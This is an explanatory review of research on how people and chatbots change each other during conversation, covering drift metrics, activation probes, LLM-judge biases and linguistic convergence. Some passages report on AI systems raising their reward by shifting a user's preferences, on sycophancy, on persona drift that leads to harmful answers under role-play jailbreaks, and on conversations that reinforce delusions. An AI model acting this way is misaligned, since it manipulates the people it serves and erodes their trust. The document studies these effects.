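# Measuring how people and AI systems change each other during interaction

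## Why alignment research began to measure people as well as models

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act in keeping with human values, intentions and preferences. For most of the field's history, researchers have focused on training and testing models. Some have begun to measure the people in the conversation too, mostly in 2025 and 2026. People who talk with chatbots can come away with new opinions, plans or writing habits, and a chatbot's replies can shift with what the person writes. Much of the difficulty in measuring these changes is *attribution*, which means determining whether a change came from the person, the model, their combination or something outside the conversation.

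In an invented example, a tenant named Dana asks a chatbot for a friendly note reminding her landlord to return a deposit. The chatbot drafts one and adds that the delay may have an innocent explanation. Dana replies that he has done this before, and the next draft is firmer. She calls him a crook. Two messages later, the draft calls him dishonest and threatens court. By the sixth *round* (a user message and its reply, each of which is a *turn*), Dana has decided to sue. She has also learned that landlords in her area face a legal deadline for returning deposits, which is true and useful, and she has started writing in numbered points, as the chatbot does.

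Dana and the model have both moved away from their *baseline*, the behaviour against which an observer measures change (here, their behaviour in the first round). Researchers call such gradual movement *drift*. The term doesn't imply that the change is harmful or has a particular cause. Someone testing the model alone would send it Dana's first message, get the polite note and correctly give it a good mark. But the test would miss everything that happened to Dana, as well as the threatening letter, which the model wrote only after several more messages from her. The tester also couldn't tell what caused the changes. Dana's anger may have made the drafts firmer, the firmer drafts may have made her angrier, or she may have argued with the landlord by phone between messages.

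### What the usual test holds still

In a standard evaluation, researchers give a model a fixed set of prompts and score its replies against an answer key, a rule or a person's judgement of which of two replies is better. The benchmark TruthfulQA scores whether factual answers are true, IFEval scores whether the model followed instructions, and Chatbot Arena collects people's votes between pairs of replies.

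Training also often treats people's preferences as fixed. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training chatbots, labellers rank sample outputs, a reward model learns to predict their rankings, and developers then train the chatbot to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward model reflects what the labellers preferred when they ranked the outputs, even if a later user's preferences change during a conversation.

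*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) audited ten influential benchmarks, plus one that tests LLM judges (language models that label or score messages). Two trained coders, neither of them an author, read each benchmark's documentation and scored it from 0 to 2 on eight aspects of interaction. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). None of the eleven benchmarks measured whether a reply helps the user check it. Only τ-bench earned even partial credit for measuring whether users can steer how the model reaches an answer. Four benchmarks tested interaction, but each covered a different part of it. CURATe, for instance, tests whether a model retains and applies facts about a particular user, while Common Ground tests how well the two parties repair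 misunderstandings. The sample is small and the scale is coarse, but five further benchmarks did not change the main result.

The same paper makes a logical argument that I think is stronger than the audit because it does not depend on which benchmarks the auditors picked.

 

Vishwarupe and colleagues write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model's weights, S is the scaffolding around the model (prompt, memory, retrieval, interface, tools), and C is the context, including who the users are. Suppose two clinics deploy the same model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to it, while the other adds instructions to ask about history, current medication and allergies before recommending anything. The two systems behave differently despite having the same weights, so testing M alone cannot distinguish them. In their experiment with 180 transcripts, three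 models and four scaffolds, the same prompt for helping users verify answers raised one model's score to the top of the scale and left another's unchanged.

That formula includes Dana only as part of C, a setting that somebody could in principle hold constant. If she changes as she reads the replies, she doesn't fit that description.

Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem*, argue that machine-learning methods treat a user's intent as hidden but stable, something the system can recover by asking enough questions, whereas people often work out what they want while they use the system. For example, a student with a vague idea asks for an essay and gets a polished one. The essay already has a structure and a line of argument, and the student may anchor on them without having considered any others. Jo and colleagues tried two methods built for longer conversations.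 CollabLLM frequently produced finished work too early, and STaR-GATE tended to ask generic questions. The trials were qualitative and used chosen scenarios, so they show that these failures occur but not how often. If a reply helped to form the user's goal, the user's satisfaction is not independent evidence that the reply was good, because the user is judging it against a goal it shaped.

That values move was no secret. A 2022 column in Quanta Magazine listed changes over lifetimes and generations among the known obstacles to teaching machines human values. A formal treatment came from Micah Carroll and colleagues in 2024, and Shen, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Alignment*, a tutorial at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, presented it as a model of the problem. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a fixed reward function R(s, a) gives the value of taking action a in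 state s. Carroll and colleagues let the reward depend on the person's cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates an action:

R_θ(s, a), where θ can change over time and the AI system's own actions can change it.

Dana would have marked the threatening letter down at round one, but she would mark it up at round six. Someone has to decide which θ counts, and a system that can shift θ may raise its score by changing the person instead of serving her.

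### The bidirectional framework

Part of the trouble was the word "alignment" itself. *Who understands alignment anyway* (Jessica, 2024), a post on a statistics blog, noted complaints that the term was nebulous, including some from human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use technology. About a month later, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) tried to clarify it in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They reviewed work published between January 2019 and January 2024, narrowing 34,213 publications to 411, which thirteen researchers coded by topic.

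The resulting framework has two directions. "Aligning AI to humans" is the familiar work of getting human values and instructions into AI systems. "Aligning humans to AI" concerns how people adjust their thinking and behaviour to AI, and how to support them as they do. *Bidirectional alignment* is the view that alignment covers both. Each direction has two research questions.

| Direction | Research question | Work that falls under it |
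|---|---|---|
| AI to humans | Which values do researchers study, and how do people specify them? | Written principles, ratings, rankings |
| AI to humans | How can developers build those values into AI? | Training on human feedback, prompting, benchmarks |
| Humans to AI | How do people learn to perceive, explain and critique AI? | AI literacy, explanations, audits, adjusting trust |
| Humans to AI | How do people and society change their behaviour in response? | Collaboration, tutoring, effects on decisions and jobs |

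In the papers Shen and colleagues reviewed, automatic evaluation was far more common than evaluation with people involved. Studies of how people understand AI concentrated on explaining particular decisions, and few taught people general skills for using and criticising AI systems. Most work on collaboration assumed an assistant less capable than its user, an assumption that looks more dated every year. Above all, the review found that researchers had largely overlooked long-term change and the part interaction plays in it. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their sample came mainly from computing and mostly left out psychology and cognitive science, so this finding applies to machine learning and neighbouring fields up to early 2024 and is little guide to what psychologists knew.

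The idea spread through conferences. In *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2025), Shen, Knearem and colleagues convened a group at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, and described existing alignment research as static and unidirectional. They then brought the framework to NeurIPS in a position paper, *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2025), and now used the phrase "aligning humans *with* AI". *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) sets out a research agenda for AI that aligns with people during interaction, drawing on social-science accounts of how people collaborate.

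Turning the framework into measurements is a separate problem. The benchmark audit by Vishwarupe and colleagues took two of its eight dimensions from Shen's review: whether a system retains context over many turns, and whether it adapts to the particular user. Both are properties of the system, and none of the eight measures whether the person ends the conversation with different beliefs or habits.

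### Whether people should adapt, and whether they do

The framework combines two claims without distinguishing them. The normative claim is that people should get help adapting to AI. The measurement claim is that people change when they use AI, so researchers should measure those changes. To support the measurement claim, Shen and colleagues cite a study by Li and colleagues in which AI assistance changed how people perceived their writing, how they wrote and how well they performed. The finding doesn't establish whether to encourage or prevent such changes. Someone who thinks people should adapt to chatbots as little as possible would also have good reason to want the measurements.

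An obvious objection to the normative claim is that "aligning humans to AI" could become an excuse for making people fit machines. A company whose chatbot misreads vague requests can improve the chatbot or teach customers to write better prompts, and teaching customers may well be cheaper. Because the framework counts help with prompting as human adaptation, it could make teaching customers instead of improving the chatbot seem respectable.

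*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) predates the framework but sharpens the worry. It argues that AI systems that do what people intend can still reduce human agency, because their solutions increasingly affect what people choose. Developers would therefore need to treat preserving agency as a separate goal. If so, a smooth fit between a person and a system is weak evidence that things are going well.

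*Co-Alignment* (2025), which supports mutual adaptation, reports a 46% improvement in what it calls synergy when both parties adapt. It used surrogates in place of people, so the result does not yet show how real people would respond. The method limits adaptation with a "KL budget", a cap based on a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The paper concedes that such a cap does not settle how much influence over human thinking is acceptable.

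The 2024 review's nearest answer to this objection is its definition of adaptation, which includes understanding and critiquing AI. Its list of topics also includes choosing not to adopt AI. The review presents the bidirectional view as giving people the power to spot risky behaviour and stop it, and under the heading of safeguarding co-adaptation it calls for override mechanisms, training exercises and monitoring tools. In the later tutorial, Shen and colleagues added that people are also "subjects", vulnerable to persuasion and manipulation. These points answer the crude version of the objection, but they don't explain how to tell useful adaptation from putting up with a faulty tool. Making that distinction requires records of how people actually change.

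### What changes in a model, and what changes in a person

A language model's weights, the numbers that training sets, normally stay fixed during a conversation. Its input does not. To produce each reply, the model processes the transcript so far, or as much of it as fits, along with any instructions from the developer. In symbols, reply y at round t is a draw from

p_W(y_t | x_1, y_1, …, x_t),

where the x terms are the user's messages, the earlier y terms are the model's own replies, and W is the weights. At round six W is what it was at round one, but the list after the bar has grown, and in Dana's case it now contains angry messages and stern drafts. With an empty transcript and no stored memory, the same first message would again tend to produce a polite note. "Tend to" matters, because models usually sample their replies with some randomness, and a difference between two replies need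 not be drift at all.

Experimenters can also change a model's behaviour without retraining it. *Model vs. User* (2026) lists methods including system prompts, rewritten inputs and direct changes to the model's internal activations. Over longer periods, memory features carry material from one conversation into the next, and retraining changes the model's weights.

Unlike a model, a person can't be reset by starting a new conversation. She may learn something, as Dana learned about the deadline, and still know it next week. An argument may persuade her. She may imitate the chatbot's phrasing without changing her opinions, or she may get tired. A scorer who sees only her messages will often struggle to tell these apart, since a curt sixth message could come from conviction or boredom.

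In research on dialogue, "alignment" has a different meaning, related to imitation. It refers to speakers becoming more alike in vocabulary, grammar or style, and does not imply that they share values. A less confusing term is *convergence*, which means that one participant's language or behaviour becomes more like the other's. Dana's numbered points are an example of convergence, but they are not evidence that she and the chatbot agree about landlords. Similarly, a chatbot can copy her slang without adopting her values.

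In the journal *AI & Society* in 2026, Ozturkcan and colleagues proposed that repeatedly dealing with sociable machines makes people more machine-like, which they call "robotoid humanness". The paper is entirely theoretical, as ScienceAlert reported, and they collected no data. The University of Birmingham nevertheless announced in a press release, *Interacting with customer service AI can make people act more like robots*, that the research "has found" effects on how consumers see themselves. The Star's article stresses the lack of experiments but has an alarming headline, *Scientists warn about a creepy new AI side effect on humans* (2026).

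Experiments on a related question, how exposure to AI changes people's attitudes towards other people, have had mixed results. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* describes one study in which participants who saw robots behave emotionally, for example by dancing, became more likely to support inhumane workplace practices such as replacing workers' meals with shakes. In another study, robots with extreme, non-humanlike abilities led participants to see real people as more human. These studies don't measure what happens over the rounds of a conversation, but they suggest that the direction of change depends on the machine.

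The size of the drift does not show whether the change is good. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong dose for a medicine, then gives the right one after the user corrects it. In another conversation, it starts with the right dose and switches to a wrong one because the user insists. Both conversations would get the same score on a measure of how far the model moved towards the user. Similarly, a user may give up a false belief after reading a sound explanation, or take up a false one, as in conversations that reinforce a delusion. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs information from outside the transcript, such as which dose is correct.

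## Scoring both participants on the same scale

To measure how Dana and the chatbot changed, researchers can pick a trait that messages from either of them can show, such as hostility towards the landlord, and score every message for it on the same scale. This produces a series of scores for each participant. The researchers then choose a baseline and summarize each series in one or two numbers that describe how the scores changed.

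Each of these choices can change the result. If the researchers had scored politeness, Dana might have seemed not to change at all, because a person can stay polite while threatening to sue. A baseline from her first message captures change within the conversation, while one from her emails to a friend would also pick up the way she writes to chatbots in general.

### Five ways to get a score

| Instrument | How it produces a score | Works on the person? | Works on the model? | Common problem |
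|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | Counts words from a list, such as insults, as a share of the message | Yes | Yes | Misses sarcasm and negation |
| Embedding | Converts text into a list of numbers (a vector), so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors | Yes | Yes | Picks up topic and length along with the trait |
| LLM judge | A language model rates the message according to written instructions | Yes | Yes | Has biases of its own |
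| Questionnaire | The participant answers set questions | Yes | It produces answers, but what they measure is unclear | Asking can change later behaviour |
| Activation probe | A formula converts numbers inside the network into a trait score | No | Yes, with access to the network | The score's meaning can change during a conversation |

The first three need only text, so researchers can apply them to both columns. But a word list or a judge may be much more accurate on one column than the other, because Dana writes one angry line and the chatbot answers with 300 words under headings.

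*Activations* are the numbers a network computes as it processes text. To build a probe, researchers collect activations for labelled examples and fit a formula that predicts the labels from the activations. *Model vs. User* built probes for ten human values. Given one text that expressed a value and one that didn't, the probes scored the first higher 82% to 84% of the time. Researchers can't take a comparable reading from Dana as she types.

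Beliefs, by contrast, are harder to measure in a model than in a person. Dana might adjust her answer to please researchers who ask whether she thinks her landlord is dishonest, but she has a lasting opinion to report, and they can ask her again next week. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the model Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions about its own consciousness. It matched their answer key 86.4% of the time with an empty transcript and 36.4% after they had inserted a conversation about machine consciousness. Its accuracy on general factual questions fell only from 99% to 95%. When the inserted script had two copies of a model arguing for and against being conscious, the internal representations flipped back and forth with each speaker. Lampinen and colleagues read this as role-play, not as a change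 in what the model knows. A questionnaire is therefore useful for showing what a model would answer at a given point in a given transcript, but it is weak evidence of a belief.

### From a column of scores to a single number

*SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) used a questionnaire in this limited way. It generates conversations between two models, one of which plays a client with a written persona. Before the conversation, the client model answers three questions about its values, how it copes with stress and what motivates it. At later points, a separate call to the same model receives the transcript so far and answers the same questions. Those answers never enter the conversation, so they don't affect it. Nobody can do that with a person, because asking Dana at round three whether she trusts her landlord may change what she writes at round four.

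To compare answers, Luo and Laban embed them. If A_0 is the answer before the conversation, A_t the answer at round t, and E(·) the embedding, then

D_t = 1 − cos(E(A_0), E(A_t)), where cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

This is the *cosine distance* from the baseline answer. It runs from 0, when the vectors point the same way, to 2, when they point in opposite directions. If the baseline vector were (1, 0) and the later one (0.8, 0.6), the cosine would be 0.8 and the distance 0.2. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the calculation is the same. The distance doesn't show which way the answer changed, so 0.2 could mean a calmer client or a more anxious one. It can also rise when the model only rewords its answer, although Luo and Laban assume that paraphrasing has little effect on embeddings.

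They summarise the whole path with the *area under the drift curve*. With measurements one round apart, joined by straight lines, that is

Area = Σ (D_t + D_{t+1}) / 2, summed over each pair of neighbouring measurements.

Longer conversations accumulate more area, so comparisons need equal lengths or a division by length.

Luo and Laban used the measure to compare two ways of feeding the transcript to the models. The standard way attaches role labels that may not match each model's position in the conversation. Their alternative relabels the history so that each model's messages are marked as its own when the transcript is fed to it. With GPT-4o-mini in both roles, relabelling lowered drift by between 0.024 and 0.042, depending on the question. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it also lowered drift on values and coping, but the 0.006 reduction on motivation was indistinguishable from chance.

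*Model vs. User*, which tested ways of steering a model towards chosen values, summarises a path with two simpler numbers. For scores A_1 to A_T,

Average level = (A_1 + A_2 + … + A_T) / T

Net drift = A_T − A_1

Suppose Dana's conversation had gone differently and lasted five rounds. A judge scores hostility from 0 to 10:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average level | Net drift | Area away from round 1 |
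|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 2 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Chatbot | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Dana got angry and calmed down, while the chatbot never moved. Their average levels and net drifts are identical. The area does separate them. Dana's distances from her first score are 0, 3, 5, 2 and 0, which give 1.5 + 4 + 3.5 + 1 = 10. (These are absolute distances. With signed ones, a rise above the baseline and an equal fall below it would cancel.)

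Net drift is also fragile because it depends on only two messages. Many conversations end with "thanks", and a polite last message can hide an hour of anger. The area wouldn't show whether Dana's anger peaked early or late, but a plot of the two columns would, and it is easy to make.

### Following a model's persona through its activations

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction in a model's activations that shows how closely it is keeping to its usual assistant persona. They worked with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted each model to play 275 characters, including consultants, pirates and ghosts, and to answer 240 questions in each role. An LLM judge filtered out responses that didn't fit the role. The axis is a subtraction:

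axis = (average activations as the ordinary assistant) − (average activations across the characters).

A reply's score is the average of its activations, projected onto this axis. A high score means the model is close to its default persona, so the baseline is the model's trained default, not its first reply to a particular user.

Three other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) took turns playing the human, as *simulated users*. Each pairing produced 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four subject areas. In coding and writing help, the models drifted slightly but stayed within their usual range. They drifted well outside it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. This pattern appeared in all three tested models with all three simulated users. However, the published curves average many conversations, so they don't show whether a typical one drifted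 steadily or in sudden jumps. The later points on the curves also exclude conversations that ended early.

Lu and colleagues found that low scores tended to follow emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its own experience. An embedding of the latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. They conclude that the model's position depends more on the latest message than on its previous position. That is plausible, but the regression left out the previous position, so it didn't compare the two influences. If they are right, some "persona drift" may simply reflect simulated users raising increasingly personal subjects.

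The axis has some connection to behaviour. In two-round tests, models whose first reply was further from the assistant persona more often gave harmful answers to the next question (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). Keeping the activations from falling below a typical level reduced harmful responses to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss of performance on four benchmarks. But distance from the assistant persona does not measure harm, since the demon role gave more harmful answers than the angel role even though both were about equally far from the assistant.

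All such measurements assume that a direction means the same thing at round 15 as it did at round 1. Lampinen and colleagues found that this assumption can fail. They trained a probe to separate true answers from false ones, even when a user told the model to answer everything backwards. During conversations about consciousness and chakras, the probe still handled basic science correctly, but it scored false answers about the conversation's topic as more factual than true ones. Scripts written by a different model caused similar reversals. The study didn't test the Assistant Axis, which may be steadier. Anyone using a fixed probe should still test it at several points in the conversation, with questions on the conversation's own topic, because general questions would have missed this failure.

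### Showing people the model's drift

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, put scores of this kind on the user's screen. Their 246 participants, recruited online in the United States, each had two ten-minute chats with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In one it was a standard assistant and in the other a bold character willing to role-play. The researchers tracked empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, sophistication and roboticness. For each trait they computed

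s = (a·v) / ‖v‖²,

where v is the trait's direction and a is the activations at the last token (the last piece of text) of the user's message. The score therefore describes the model just before it replies. Lu and colleagues average over the reply itself, and *Model vs. User* takes its reading after the reply has ended, so numbers from the three studies are not interchangeable.

Participants saw no display in the first session. In the second, 81 saw none, 85 saw a fixed chart based only on the chatbot's instructions, and 80 saw a chart that updated after every message, with a panel showing how a trait had changed. Participants rated the six traits before and after each chat. Karny and colleagues put ratings and scores on a scale from −1 to 1 and measured the typical gap between them (the root-mean-square error).

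Without a display, people did badly, and talking to the chatbot didn't help. In the first session, the average error before chatting was 0.57 for the assistant and 0.63 for the role-play character. After chatting, the error was 0.64 and 0.69, measured against the model's average score over the conversation.

In the second session, participants with either display had smaller errors than those without (d = −0.36, where d is the difference between groups in standard deviations). If errors follow a bell curve, about 64% of people with a display would beat the average person without one. Participants with the updating chart had smaller errors than those with the fixed one (d = −0.32, p = .037), and displays helped mostly in the role-play chats. People who never saw a display became more confident that they could predict the model, but their accuracy did not improve.

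I would interpret "accuracy" carefully here, because the display showed participants the same internal score that serves as the answer key. Karny and colleagues reply that participants had to judge the whole conversation, so copying one reading wouldn't be enough. That is true, but someone could roughly average the readings and do well without understanding the model any better.

One participant ignored the updating chart, called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the top empathy rating. The chatbot's internal empathy score had been negative throughout, averaging −0.38, so the study counts the rating as a large error. The participant may have missed something, or the replies may have been kind and the probe wrong about them. The error formula can't distinguish between these possibilities because it includes no outside judgement of the replies.

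The probes passed a validation test in which the researchers wrote chatbot instructions calling for ten levels of each trait. The scores closely followed the levels in the instructions (R² of at least 0.90). The evidence for the sycophancy probe looked weaker in simulated conversations, where messages written to make the standard assistant more sycophantic raised its sycophancy score by only 0.06.

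### When one participant's words affect the other's score

Dana's column has no probe, so researchers often use an LLM judge to score her messages. Showing the judge the conversation so far can create the appearance of influence where there is none. Suppose Dana writes, "He still hasn't answered." The judge scores this message 2 for hostility when it is shown alone, but reads the same words as angry and scores them 4 when the chatbot's stern draft appears above them. The stern draft will then seem to have made Dana angrier.

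In symbols, let h_t be the score Dana's message earns alone and m_{t−1} the score of the chatbot's previous message. If the judge reports

h_t + λ m_{t−1},

then a regression of Dana's reported scores on the chatbot's earlier ones returns the true slope plus λ. With no real influence at all, the researcher still finds λ. It can also be negative, if a mild message looks milder beside a harsh one, and then it hides influence that exists.

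*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) measured contagion in online comments, meaning how much likelier a reply is to be toxic when the comment above it is toxic. The ratio was 2.48 among human raters who saw only the reply and 3.36 among those who also saw the comment above. For all seven language models tested, contagion was lower in the ratings made with the earlier comment visible. Researchers therefore can't assume a sign for λ and subtract it.

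A judge's own earlier verdicts can also affect its scores. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models to make yes/no judgements, either in a clean session or after a run of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" verdicts. The history shifted the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average, and five earlier verdicts had as much effect as fifty. The shift was about twice as large for items on which the model was already uncertain. The estimate is shaky because about 7% of responses were unreadable, and the effect nearly vanishes under the least favourable assumption about them. Temkit recommends an easy fix, which is to use a fresh session for every item.

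*Blind scoring* combines both precautions. The judge sees each message alone, in a new session. This keeps the other participant's words out of the score, but it doesn't make the judge accurate. Yue and Vance found that Claude Haiku, scoring comments one at a time, flagged 12% of harmless comments that contained no "you" and 51% of those with four or more. Replies deep in a thread say "you" more often, so Haiku's scores showed toxicity rising with depth, while human labels showed a slight fall. The bias did not appear in the human–chatbot dialogues they also tested, but any wording that becomes more common as a chat goes on could create a similar false trend.

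Checking the judge's overall agreement with people may not catch this. Yue and Vance prove that even a judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.9 could report a clear rise or a clear fall on the same comments. In a smaller example from SPASM, Luo and Laban used a judge to detect "echoing", where one model slips into its partner's role. The judge agreed with human annotators on 86% of a sample of conversations with the standard history format. With the relabelled format, it flagged between 3% and 24% of conversations, depending on the models, but the annotators found no echoing. To correct the judge's estimate, Yue and Vance use human labels from a sample chosen with known probabilities. A thousand of these labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false rise.

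Blind scoring also discards information. A rater who sees only "Yes, do it" can't tell whether it approves a polite reminder or a lawsuit. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify Conversation Threads in Collaborative Learning* (2025), a model used to identify messages that draw out a response from others agreed best with human coders when it was given recent messages, each labeled with its thread. The design of *Words Like Knives* (2025) could be used to measure how much is lost for a given trait. Models rated each message alone, then with the full conversation, then with the speakers' backstory as well, and the researchers compared each set of ratings with human ones.

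Researchers can score every message both blind and in context, using the blind scores to estimate influence and the in-context scores to understand what happened. They can also test the judge by replacing the chatbot's message with one from an unrelated conversation. Dana never saw that message, so any change in her score comes from the judge.

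## Convergence in wording and tone

Dana began writing in numbered points after a few exchanges with a chatbot that writes the same way. To find out whether she picked up the habit from the chatbot, a researcher could start by counting her lists, which doesn't require an LLM judge or access to the model's activations. Most research on convergence in wording uses similar counts, usually of ordinary words that people rarely notice.

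Linguists and psychologists studied such changes for decades before people could chat with language models. According to *communication accommodation theory*, people adjust their speech towards or away from their conversation partner's for social reasons, such as winning approval or marking a difference in status. Another explanation is that much of the adjustment is automatic, because a phrase comes to mind more easily when someone has just heard it. In a 1982 experiment, Levelt and Kelter phoned shopkeepers and asked, "At what time does your shop close?" The shopkeepers tended to include "at" in their answers too. Dana may have little social reason to imitate a machine she doesn't need to impress, but she may do so anyway if the adjustment is automatic.

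### A score with a direction

When Dana and the chatbot become more alike, either of them may have moved. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee (2011), in *Chameleons in imagined conversations*, used a measure that scores each participant separately. It starts from a feature that a message either contains or lacks, such as a negation ("not", "never"). If A writes a message and B replies, then

B's score = P(b | a) − P(b).

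P(b) is the share of B's replies to A that contain the feature. P(b | a) is the same share, counting only replies to messages in which A used the feature. Subtracting P(b) from P(b | a) corrects for how often B usually uses negations.

Suppose an assistant uses a negation in 50 of its 100 replies to a user. Forty of the user's messages contain a negation, and the assistant uses one in 24 of its 40 replies to those messages. Its score is 24/40 − 50/100 = 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. A score of 0 would mean that the user's negations made no difference, and a negative score would mean that the assistant was less likely to use a negation after the user had used one. The user's score is the same calculation with the roles swapped, based on what the user writes after each of the assistant's replies.

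Earlier researchers had measured convergence with correlations. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee objected that a correlation lowers the measured convergence whenever the second speaker uses a feature in reply to a message that lacked it. For example, the message "What?" contains no articles, but a reply containing "the" is little evidence that the second speaker is refusing to match the first speaker's wording.

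Researchers measured convergence in 220,579 exchanges from the scripts of 617 films. The characters converged on each of nine families of *function words* (articles, prepositions, pronouns and other small words that hold sentences together). Echoing might win a character another character's approval, but the screenwriter who writes both parts gains nothing from it. This suggests that echoing is at least partly a habit people have when producing dialogue.

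Two checks in that study are worth copying. When Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee compared a line with a later one instead of the immediate reply, convergence fell, sometimes steeply. It also fell when they shuffled the order of each character's lines within a conversation. Shuffling keeps the subject and both characters' habits the same and breaks only the link between a line and its reply, so the lost part of the score must depend on that link.

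The measure is deliberately narrow and doesn't detect whether Dana uses more negations with the chatbot than with her sister, or whether she slowly picks up a habit over an hour.

### ChatGPT and its users in eight languages

In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) applied this measure to WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to share. The sample has up to 5,000 conversations of 2 to 10 rounds in each of eight languages (English, Chinese, French, Italian, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Turkish). For comparison, Blevins used two English collections of conversations between people. DailyDialog contains everyday conversations, and the Ubuntu corpus contains chats in which one person helps another with a computer problem.

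Besides the nine families of function words, Blevins scored the 100 commonest nouns in each collection. Where the dictionaries allowed, each noun had to have at least one synonym, so that repeating it was a choice. (They didn't always allow it. The list of Turkish nouns includes "the" and "and", apparently from users who mixed in English.) The English results were:

| Who is replying | Function words, average | Negations only | Nouns |
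|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to its user | 0.068 | 0.213 | 0.442 |
| User to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.081 | 0.141 |
| DailyDialog speakers to each other | 0.036 | −0.005* | 0.132 |
| Ubuntu, person asking for help | 0.022 | 0.012* | 0.104 |
| Ubuntu, person helping | 0.020 | 0.011* | 0.103 |

*Not distinguishable from zero.

When a user's message contained one of the nouns studied, ChatGPT's reply was on average 44 percentage points more likely than usual to contain it. Some of that is inevitable, since an answer about a file has to mention the file. The increase for function words was about 7 points for ChatGPT and 3.5 for its users. Blevins concludes that ChatGPT over-converges, while people accommodate it as they would another person.

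ChatGPT converged more than its users in all eight languages. Its average score was roughly two to three times theirs for function words and three to four times theirs for nouns. The human comparison exists only in English, however, so the results don't establish whether users in the other seven languages behave unusually.

Convergence did not build up consistently over the rounds. Blevins fitted a straight line for each combination of speaker, language and word type. Ten of the 32 slopes were statistically significant, more than the one or two expected by chance, but they pointed in different directions. In Russian, function-word convergence rose for both ChatGPT and its users, and in Portuguese it fell for both. In Chinese, noun convergence fell for both, steeply for ChatGPT. In English, the only significant slope was a small rise in how often ChatGPT repeated nouns.

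These conversations used GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, both now several generations old. An earlier study, *Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025), tested sixteen other models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, though they aren't recent either. It took existing dialogues between two people and had the models write one speaker's lines from the sixth turn on. It then compared each model-written line with what the person had actually written there and with a random line from the same collection. The models' lines had higher average function-word similarity than the random lines in 44 of 48 combinations of model and dataset. In 79% of combinations, the models also reused more of the previous message's words than the original human speaker did.

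Models trained to follow instructions generally converged less than versions trained only to predict text. The exception was proper nouns, which instruction-trained models repeated more than people did. Blevins and colleagues think that instruction training leads models to add new information, which would lower the share of repeated words. If so, over-convergence partly depends on how developers train a chatbot, and the figures for GPT-4 may not apply to its successors.

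This turn-replacement design makes it easier to attribute convergence to the model, because the other speaker's lines were fixed in advance and could not have adapted to it. But the design is less like a conversation, because the other speaker is still answering the original lines rather than the model's replacements, and because the dialogues came from film scripts, radio interviews and exercises by English learners.

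Findings of convergence can depend heavily on the measure. In their sample of film dialogues, Blevins and colleagues found that human-written replies were more similar to the preceding line than random lines were on only one family of function words, auxiliary verbs. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee had found convergence on all nine families in the same corpus, but they used far more exchanges and checked whether a word type was present, while Blevins and colleagues compared how often it occurred.

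### How long replies shrink the user's score

The claim that people treat ChatGPT like another person has a weakness in the arithmetic. B's overall rate is a weighted average of the rates after messages with and without the feature:

P(b) = P(a) · P(b | a) + (1 − P(a)) · P(b | not a).

Substituting this into the score gives

P(b | a) − P(b) = (1 − P(a)) · [P(b | a) − P(b | not a)].

The term in brackets is the difference between how often B uses the feature in replies to messages that contain it and in replies to messages that don't, so it measures how strongly B responds. The factor in front depends only on how often A uses the feature. In the example above, the assistant used a negation in 26 of its 60 replies to messages without one, or 43%, so the difference is about 0.17 and the score is 0.6 × 0.17 = 0.10, as before.

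Suppose Dana uses an article in 70% of her messages after a message containing one, and in 30% after a message without one. Her contrast is 0.40. A friend who sends her short texts uses an article in 40% of them, so Dana's score with the friend is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. The chatbot writes long replies, and 95% of them contain an article, so her score with the chatbot is 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02. Her score with the friend is twelve times her score with the chatbot, even though she responds to both in the same way.

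Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee noted that the score could fall when A uses a feature more often. Blevins reports no control for message length, and the lengths differ greatly. Based on the corpus totals, English WildChat averages about 427 tokens per round, compared with 28 in DailyDialog and 40 in Ubuntu. *Who Accommodates Whom?* (Chen, Guan and Jeong, 2026) found a median of 18 tokens for user messages and 271 for chatbot replies in a sample of later WildChat conversations. A reply of 271 tokens will contain words from most function-word families.

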